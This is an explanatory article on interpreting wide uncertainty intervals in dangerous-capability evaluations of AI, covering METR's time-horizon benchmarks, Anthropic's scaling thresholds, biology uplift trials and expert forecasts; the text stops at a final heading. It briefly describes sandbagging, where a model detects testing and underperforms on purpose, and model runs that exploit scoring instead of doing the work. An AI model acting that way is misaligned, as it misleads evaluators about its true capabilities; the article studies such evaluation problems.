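# Acting on wide uncertainty intervals in dangerous-capability evaluations

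## What a wide interval is and why it matters for release decisions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the AI developer Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an uncertainty interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, sets a threshold at 2 times.

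The best guess is just below the line, and the interval extends well to either side of it. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express quotes these figures from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. They are based on benchmark scores and concern a company's research rather than any one model. But developers and outside testers regularly get results like this when they test whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. That leaves the problem of what to do with a model when the evidence is consistent with it being either dangerous or not.

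### How a test result reaches a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause catastrophic harm, such as hacking, designing biological weapons or manipulating people. Evaluators cannot stage a catastrophe, so they use proxy tasks. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) divides the procedure into four steps. Evaluators list the ways a system might cause harm, design proxy tasks for those harms, and try to get the model to perform the tasks. If it can, the developer takes a required action, such as withholding the model or stopping its training until the risk has been dealt with. The procedure relies on the inference that a model probably lacks the dangerous ability if skilled evaluators cannot get it to perform the proxy tasks. Some evaluations test people instead of the model alone and measure uplift,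 which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it.

Developers run many of these tests on their own models. Governments have also sought access for testing, and outside evaluators such as METR test models too. METR is funded by donations and, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access and free use of their models.

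Evaluation results usually lead to action through a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability at which set safeguards or restrictions are due. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For such models, the company plans to filter dangerous requests, control access, continually try to break its own safeguards, and tighten security. Some thresholds are more binding than others. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current version separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, about which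 Anthropic writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Such frameworks have served as a foundation for law in California, New York and the European Union, so how a company interprets an ambiguous result may not remain a private matter.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm, rather than on a model's ability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition of risk used in product-safety standards, which is the probability and severity of harm to people. It also separates the analysis of a risk from the decision whether to accept it. A very capable model with strong safeguards may carry little risk, and a weaker one that anyone can modify may carry more. METR reached different conclusions about risk and capability in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's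 Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but still found it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold for capability.

### Reading an interval

Suppose a developer picks 50 hacking tasks at random from a large pool and the model solves 20 of them. The point estimate, meaning the single best-guess value, of its success rate on the pool is 40%. A different 50 tasks would have produced a somewhat different count, and a confidence interval expresses that variation. It is a range made by a method that would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. The textbook approximation is

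p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed share of successes and n the number of tasks. Here it gives 40% plus or minus 14 points, or 26% to 54%. If the developer has drawn its line at 50%, the line falls inside the interval.

With 200 tasks and 80 solved, the point estimate is the same, but the interval shrinks to between 33% and 47% and no longer includes the line. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many observations. That is cheap with automated puzzles but very expensive when each observation is a volunteer working for weeks in a laboratory. Real intervals can be much wider than these. In Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, Joel Becker of METR says he is increasingly nervous about the group's published time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model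 completes half the time), given the enormous range around the figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

A 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, given a model and prior beliefs. People often read a 95% confidence interval the same way, but a particular confidence interval does not carry that guarantee. If the developer starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, 20 successes in 50 tasks give a 95% credible interval of about 28% to 54%, almost the same as before. If the developer instead expects the model to resemble a weaker predecessor, and gives that expectation as much weight as 5 successes in 20 earlier tasks, the same test results give an interval of roughly 25% to 47%. This interval no longer includes the line, and only the prior has changed.

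METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 is a confidence interval. Converting it into a probability that the true figure exceeds 2 requires a prior, and with an uninformative prior that probability would be not far below one half.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

An interval calculated this way reflects only sampling error, which is the chance variation in which tasks or people were included in the study. It assumes that the rest of the test was sound, which is often a weak assumption in dangerous-capability evaluations.

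*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common class of software flaw. Another project then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions it works with. The model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. No sensible confidence interval around 5% would have reached 71%, and running more tasks with the original set-up would have narrowed the interval around the wrong number.

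Test tasks may also differ from the real tasks they stand for. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set will probably answer about 60% of further questions from that set, but real networks are not samples from it. The test may understate the danger because real targets allow routes that the evaluators never thought of, or overstate it because the test problems are tidier than real ones. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR raised the second possibility about its own figure of 1.9, saying the speed-up might hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

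Another source of error, absent from most other sciences, is sandbagging, in which a model may detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Training the model further on worked examples can sometimes bring out the hidden skill, but people have no examples to give for a method of attack that no human has discovered.

Sandbagging and weak attempts to draw out an ability both lower the measured value. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds. A success proves that the model has the ability, but after a failure it remains possible that a better attempt would have succeeded. Rule-in evidence (strong enough to conclude that a model is above a threshold) is therefore easier to get than rule-out evidence (strong enough to conclude that it is below one), and the true range of uncertainty often extends higher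 than the printed interval.

The analyst's choices also add uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative methods of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it judged a staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of the sample size and partly because of the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. An interval would have shown only the uncertainty due to sample size.

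### Below the line, above it, or across it

If the threshold is 2, an interval from 1.2 to 1.7 calls for no new restriction, whichever value in it is true. An interval from 2.2 to 6 is much wider, but safeguards are due at every value in it. The decision is hard when the interval crosses the threshold, however wide it is. If it runs from 1.5 to 2.8, safeguards are due at some values and not at others, so the data aren't enough to decide, and the developer has to consider the consequences of each possible mistake. An interval wholly on one side of the threshold makes the decision easy only if the test is sound. For example, a range of 3% to 8% around GPT-4 Turbo's first score would have been below almost any threshold.

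An effect may be real even when its interval crosses the line. In METR's trials of AI coding tools, the line is zero, meaning no change in the time that software developers need for a task. In early 2025 the tools made tasks take 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%, which excludes zero. In the later study (METR, 2026), developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both later intervals include zero, but METR still concluded that the tools had probably begun to speed developers up, because the developers and tasks missing from the experiment may well have been those that the tools would have helped most.

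When an interval spans the danger threshold, decision-makers risk either a false alarm, where they restrict something that turns out not to be dangerous, or a missed danger, where they fail to restrict something that is. In *Claude Mythos*, the AI commentator Zvi gives OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, an early text generator that proved harmless, as a possible false alarm, but says the concern was highly reasonable at the time. More generally, a false alarm has downsides, but it does not show that the decision was bad given what people knew.

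With the same evidence, a rule that lets fewer dangerous models go unrestricted will restrict more harmless ones. In the test of 50 tasks with a line at 50%, one rule is to restrict a model only if the whole interval lies above the line, which takes at least 32 successes. A dangerous model that can solve 60% of the pool will fall short of 32 about two times in three and be released without restrictions. The opposite rule is to restrict a model unless the whole interval lies below the line, which takes 18 successes or fewer. This rule almost always restricts the 60% model, but it also restricts a harmless model with a true rate of 40% about two times in three. The precautionary principle, which in its various forms holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm, tends to favour the second rule. Only better evidence reduces both kinds of mistake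 at once. With 200 tasks, the first rule fails to restrict the 60% model about one time in six, and the second restricts the 40% model equally often.

### What a developer can do short of a ban

In practice, a developer can choose among several responses, although these rules treat restriction as all or nothing. Anthropic alone provided examples of most of those responses in 2026.

A developer can release a model with added safeguards. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes automatic filters on Claude Fable 5 that watch for work on biology, hacking and building advanced AI. They trigger on roughly 5% of an ordinary user's queries because Anthropic accepted more false alarms to reduce misses, the same trade-off that developers face in release decisions. Safeguards can also differ by product. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying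 model, but Mythos has looser limits in biology and cybersecurity.

A developer can give access only to selected users. The first Claude Mythos could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, so Anthropic initially offered it only to cybersecurity firms, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had the same help. A limited release can become a staged one, in which the developer uses what it learned at each stage to decide whether to widen access. Fable 5, a model of the same class, was later released to the general public with its filters in place.

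A developer can also withhold a model while continuing development. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model apparently stronger than Mythos, but was not slowing development broadly. A developer can go further and delay training. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company later postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to strengthen security and alignment. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

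The strongest response is to halt training. Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to require a halt when evaluations reveal unacceptable danger or when a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind a reassuring result. The second condition is severe because it could stop a project even if its measured interval lay entirely below the danger threshold.

The appropriate response depends on where the harm would arise. Filters and limited access work against outsiders who would misuse a product, but not against a thief who copies the model itself or a model that causes damage inside the company that built it. Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal rate of progress concerns research inside the company, where withholding a product would change little. The measures it plans to take if that threshold is crossed are mostly internal: comprehensive logs of critical development work, AI systems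 that search those logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and research into defences against the best-equipped attackers.

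## Benchmark measurements and their error bars

METR's best guess for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is about 12 hours, but the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that makes Becker nervous. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she does not take the specific number literally. A developer whose threshold was one working day, or one working week, could not tell from this result whether the model had crossed it. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can trace why the interval is so wide and look for errors it does not account for.

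### From task times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed expressing benchmark scores as a time horizon, measured in the hours a human expert would need for the tasks. The model itself usually finishes much sooner.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at UC Berkeley, report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically gets about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

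The model then attempts the same tasks, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, about a thousand in all, after which reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. METR next fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

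P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length for a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half whatever the value of β. A β of 0.6 roughly reproduces METR's figures for Opus 4.6. With h at 12 hours, the curve then predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks, and it passes 80% at about 1 hour 10 minutes.

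METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which resamples the existing data as a stand-in for the wider population of tasks. It draws task families (groups of similar tasks) at random from the roughly 80 available, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again. METR repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. METR first published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the method's main authors admitted having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

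Most of the width of the error bars comes from the choice of tasks. Repeating the runs does little to reduce it, because a model usually gets the same result each time it attempts a task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. Of the sets of repeated runs, 83% were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts at a task were independent.

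### Why the intervals widened

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it can't to bracket the model's ability. As models improve, METR runs out of tasks they can't solve. The table shows the effect on METR's second task suite, released in January 2026. The figures for the first five models come from METR, and those for Opus 4.6 from Cotra. The last two columns give the distance from the estimate to each end of the interval as a ratio.

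| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
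| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The lower end stays at roughly half the estimate throughout, while the upper end moves further above it. This is because many solved tasks constrain the lower end, but the upper end depends on the few long tasks that the model failed. The upper end matters more to someone worried about missing a danger. Some of the bootstrap's random draws leave out most of those long tasks, and the fitted curve then stays above 50% until well past the longest task in the suite. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the 66-hour figure is an extrapolation to more than twice that length, and it relies on the assumption that success keeps falling along a logistic curve.

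Adding long tasks helps narrow the interval. For the January suite, METR expanded from 170 tasks to 228, and from 14 tasks of eight hours or more to 31. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the other 26. The gain was also short-lived, because Opus 4.6 came out within days of the new suite, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described that suite as nearly saturated.

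In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that the model completed some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours. METR noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that the test had reached its limit only at the 50% success level, and that plenty of headroom remains at 80% or 95%. The 80% crossing does fall among shorter tasks, where METR has more data, but it is more sensitive to the choice of curve. METR also derives it from the same two fitted numbers as the 50% figure, so it is not a separate measurement. The method breaks down at 99% because it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, by the estimate in METR's January note, and the whole suite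 contains fewer than that.

### Reanalyses of the same data

In March 2026 METR reviewed its modelling assumptions after correcting a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. It still considered task selection, which the bootstrap covers, the largest source of uncertainty, but it also found several sources that the bootstrap leaves out.

METR's time-horizon estimates depend partly on the shape of the curve fitted to the data. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Other reasonable curves reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

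A few tasks can also change the estimate. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks the estimate for Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from five machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

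The human completion times are another source of error. METR calculates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The most extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. With the noise correction and without the public tasks, four versions of the statistical model give Opus 4.6 a horizon between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, at the bottom of the published interval.

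*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, found an error in the opposite direction. METR discards failed human attempts, although a person giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Counting those attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Carrying the ordinary uncertainty in human times through to the final figures widened the intervals by only 14%. A systematic error is more serious. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than the right comparison group, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3.

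Suppose a developer had set its threshold at eight hours. The headline estimate for Opus 4.6 is above it, the estimate without public tasks is below it, and an increase of 28% to 47% would put the model at 15 to 18 hours. Most of these variations stay inside the published interval, as METR says, but the threshold is inside it too, so the analyst's choices determine which side of the threshold the best guess falls on.

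Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data with a flexible curve called a spline, combined with item-response theory, the statistics that exam boards use to estimate question difficulty and candidate ability together. They found that difficulty is nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new estimates predicted held-out results better than the version of METR's model used for comparison. For some older AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

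Today's models are well past the flat stretch, so the correction hardly affects them. The more important concern is that tasks longer than 30 hours may not follow the same line. If there is another flat stretch beyond that point, a model's horizon could go from days to weeks with little real improvement. The model would then cross a threshold written in hours too early, whereas a steep stretch would make it cross too late.

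### The November 2026 update

METR released a revised test on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

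Longer tasks let the test measure more capable models, but human completion times are hardest to get for those tasks. If METR has to estimate most of the new task lengths, as it did for long tasks in January, the revised suite will better support estimates at the upper end, but its time scale will be noisier. Open-ended tasks also need human judges, which makes each observation more expensive.

### Showing that an ability is absent

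How reassuring it is that no AI-designed evaluation was useful depends on how many the models produced. The same goes for any dangerous-capability evaluation in which a model fails everything. Suppose a model attempts n independent tasks and solves none. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

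p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A model that fails all 10 tasks in a test could still have a success rate as high as 26%, the exact 95% upper bound. If it fails all 60 tasks in a larger test, the bound is 5%. A model that can solve one task in ten has a 35% chance of failing all 10 tasks, but only a 0.2% chance of failing all 60. If the developer's threshold is a 20% success rate, 14 straight failures are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the model is below it. If the threshold is 1%, it takes 299. By the same arithmetic, METR asks for about 300 tasks per band to measure 99% reliability.

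The formula assumes independent trials, but repeated runs at one task are far from independent. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs at the same task. If 60 runs consist of ten tasks attempted six times each, and the correlation is 0.5, they carry about as much information as 17 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 5% to about 16%. A result of "no successes in 60 attempts" can therefore be much weaker evidence than it seems, and readers can't judge how much weaker unless the developer also reports the number of different tasks.

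Faulty tasks also distort results. When METR revised its suite in January, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53 others, in many cases because the description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or the task was easy to cheat on. A task that nobody could pass counts as a failure no matter how many trials are run, which makes a good model look worse than it is in a test of reliability and makes a model look safer than it is in a test for a dangerous ability.

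Ruling a capability in takes far less work than ruling it out. One genuine success may take an afternoon, but ruling a capability out can take hundreds of varied tasks, each of which may represent days of expert work.

### Reading the interval for a decision

The trend in time horizons is steadier than the level for any one model. ErnestScribbler found that estimated doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The estimates are somewhat more sensitive to the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days with the old task suite and 131 days with the new one. For models released since 2024, the estimates were 109 days and 89 days.

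A decision-maker can use those rates to convert an interval into calendar time. The range from 5.3 to 66 hours covers about 3.6 doublings, which would take between 11 and 16 months at 89 to 131 days each. Someone who can't tell whether Opus 4.6 has crossed a line somewhere in that range is therefore uncertain about the crossing date by roughly a year. If the safeguards take a year to build, the uncertainty about the model makes little difference to when the work should start.

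Comparisons between models are also a little more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks. Even so, METR argues in its January note that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

The main objection to relying on these figures is that models do better on test tasks than on real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR says that most paid work is messier. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that in the original 2025 data no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but newer evidence from inside AI companies also shows a gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two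 to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at a little over two hours, far below the roughly 16 hours that METR estimated for Mythos in the spring using its own tasks.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares agents' performance on real work with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks, both at 80% success. On real work, the agents reached that level only for tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after an adjustment in their favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The benchmark estimates were 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long a task takes a skilled newcomer to the project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor of three or four,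 so the objection holds in a weaker form.

Even the lower end of a benchmark interval is therefore not a safe minimum for what a model can do outside the test. A discount measured on one kind of work also does not carry over to another. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, so a horizon measured on software is very weak evidence of what a model can do in biology.

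Marcus's complaint that 50% is a low bar also applies less to misuse than to ordinary employment. An employer needs work that is right nearly every time, while an attacker who can retry without penalty may need only one success. With a 10% chance at each of ten separate targets, the chance of at least one success is 65%.

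## Controlled trials, expert forecasts and risk models

Benchmarks test a model working alone, but many feared catastrophes involve a person using a model. A randomised trial directly measures uplift, which is how much the model helps people do a task. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare how many in each group succeed.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

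*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

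The team had registered completion of all three core tasks in advance as its main outcome. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. This difference fell far short of that standard. The interval includes both 1, which would mean that AI made no difference, and 2, which would mean that AI doubled the success rate. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the interval corresponds to a rate with AI of between 1.6% and 17%. A developer who had set a threshold at a doubling of novices' success could not tell from this result whether the models were above or below it.

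Partial progress gave some sign of a benefit. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks (69% against 55% on one of them) and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one Bayesian model and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability of at least some benefit. This estimate uses far more of the data than a comparison of the nine completions. However, the team chose the analysis after the trial, because so few people had finished, and success on one task matters less to a would-be attacker than finishing the sequence.

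The upper end of 2.62 also applies only to people who use AI as these novices did. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Results were very different for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without, with an interval from 2.6 to 6.9. That study was also small, with ten people from outside the sciences answering written questions and 47 with science backgrounds doing the programming tasks.

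### How many people a rare outcome requires

A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For two groups of n people each, a standard approximation is

n ≈ 8.56 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with AI. The constant 8.56 gives 90% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which the formula gives 72 people per group, close to the roughly 75 they planned for. The rates they observed were much lower, and when successes are that rare, chance variation can easily hide even a doubling. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 470 people per group, or 940 in all, each spending up to 156 hours in a laboratory. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,500 per group.

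The team calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Researchers can gain statistical power by measuring something more common, such as success at intermediate steps, but then they have to argue about how much those steps matter.

### The dispute over OpenAI's 2024 trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about biological threats. All had internet access, and half of each group also had GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the effect was too small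 to be conclusive.

None of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% cut-off by the number of comparisons. Ten comparisons, for example, would each have a cut-off of 0.5%. The correction guards against researchers running many tests and reporting the one that succeeded by luck. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its article that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison.

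Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the correction was wrong here because the trial had one obvious question from the start, whether the model makes people more accurate. He also noted that experts with GPT-4 scored higher on all five tasks, and said this would happen by luck only one time in 32. That figure is too low, because the same people did all five tasks, and a slightly more able group would tend to score higher on all of them. On one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, against 1 of 25 without it. Chance alone would favour the GPT-4 group by at least that much about one time in six. Marcus is still right about the correction, because guarding against false alarms makes a missed danger more likely, and OpenAI itself wrote that missing a danger could be a much worse mistake in this kind of test.

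Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared this trial with one by the research organisation RAND, in which teams planned a biological attack with or without a chatbot. RAND found no significant difference either. A team it added later, whose members knew language models well, scored almost twice as high as the corresponding original teams, so a team's membership seemed to matter more than its access to a chatbot. Walsh noted that the same differences in score could have been significant with more participants, and that neither study tested whether anyone could make a weapon. OpenAI also said that it did not know what size of increase would be dangerous, so it could not have decided what to do from even a very precise estimate.

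### Results that describe older models

Hong and colleagues finished their trial on 22 August 2025 and published it on 18 February 2026. Participants got access to GPT-5 about six weeks into the eight-week trial, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. By the time the paper came out, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, whose time horizon on METR's software tasks was about six times that of o3, one of the models available throughout the trial. Nobody knows how to convert that gain into success in the laboratory, and the trial's interval does not account for it. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

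Delay weakens evidence that rules out a danger more than evidence that establishes one. If a trial shows that a model gives dangerous help, a more capable successor very probably does too, unless its safeguards are better, whereas a finding of little help may not hold for the next model. The finding remains useful for open-weight models of similar ability, since nobody can recall them after release.

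A more precise trial would also be slower. With the same laboratory and staff, 940 participants would need six or seven eight-week rounds, or about a year. Running the rounds at several sites at once would save time but cost more. A developer may therefore have to choose between a narrow interval for an old model and a wide one for a current model.

### What experts and forecasters expected

Even a perfect trial would show only whether people can do the work, not how many would try or how much harm would follow. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, researchers have mostly asked people for their forecasts.

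The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. Experts also gave forecasts for hypothetical advances in AI. The median was 1.5% assuming a model could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and 1.25% assuming AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In the influenza scenario, the median fell to 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to get round their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

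Most participants thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the testing group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025.

The institute also asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median respondent expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters were closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. These subgroups were small, so the ranking is uncertain.

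The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. A hypothetical government risk threshold of 0.1% per year falls inside that range.

After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Respondents also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%. They thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk of an outbreak, presumably because so much else has to happen first.

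### Multiplying uncertain steps

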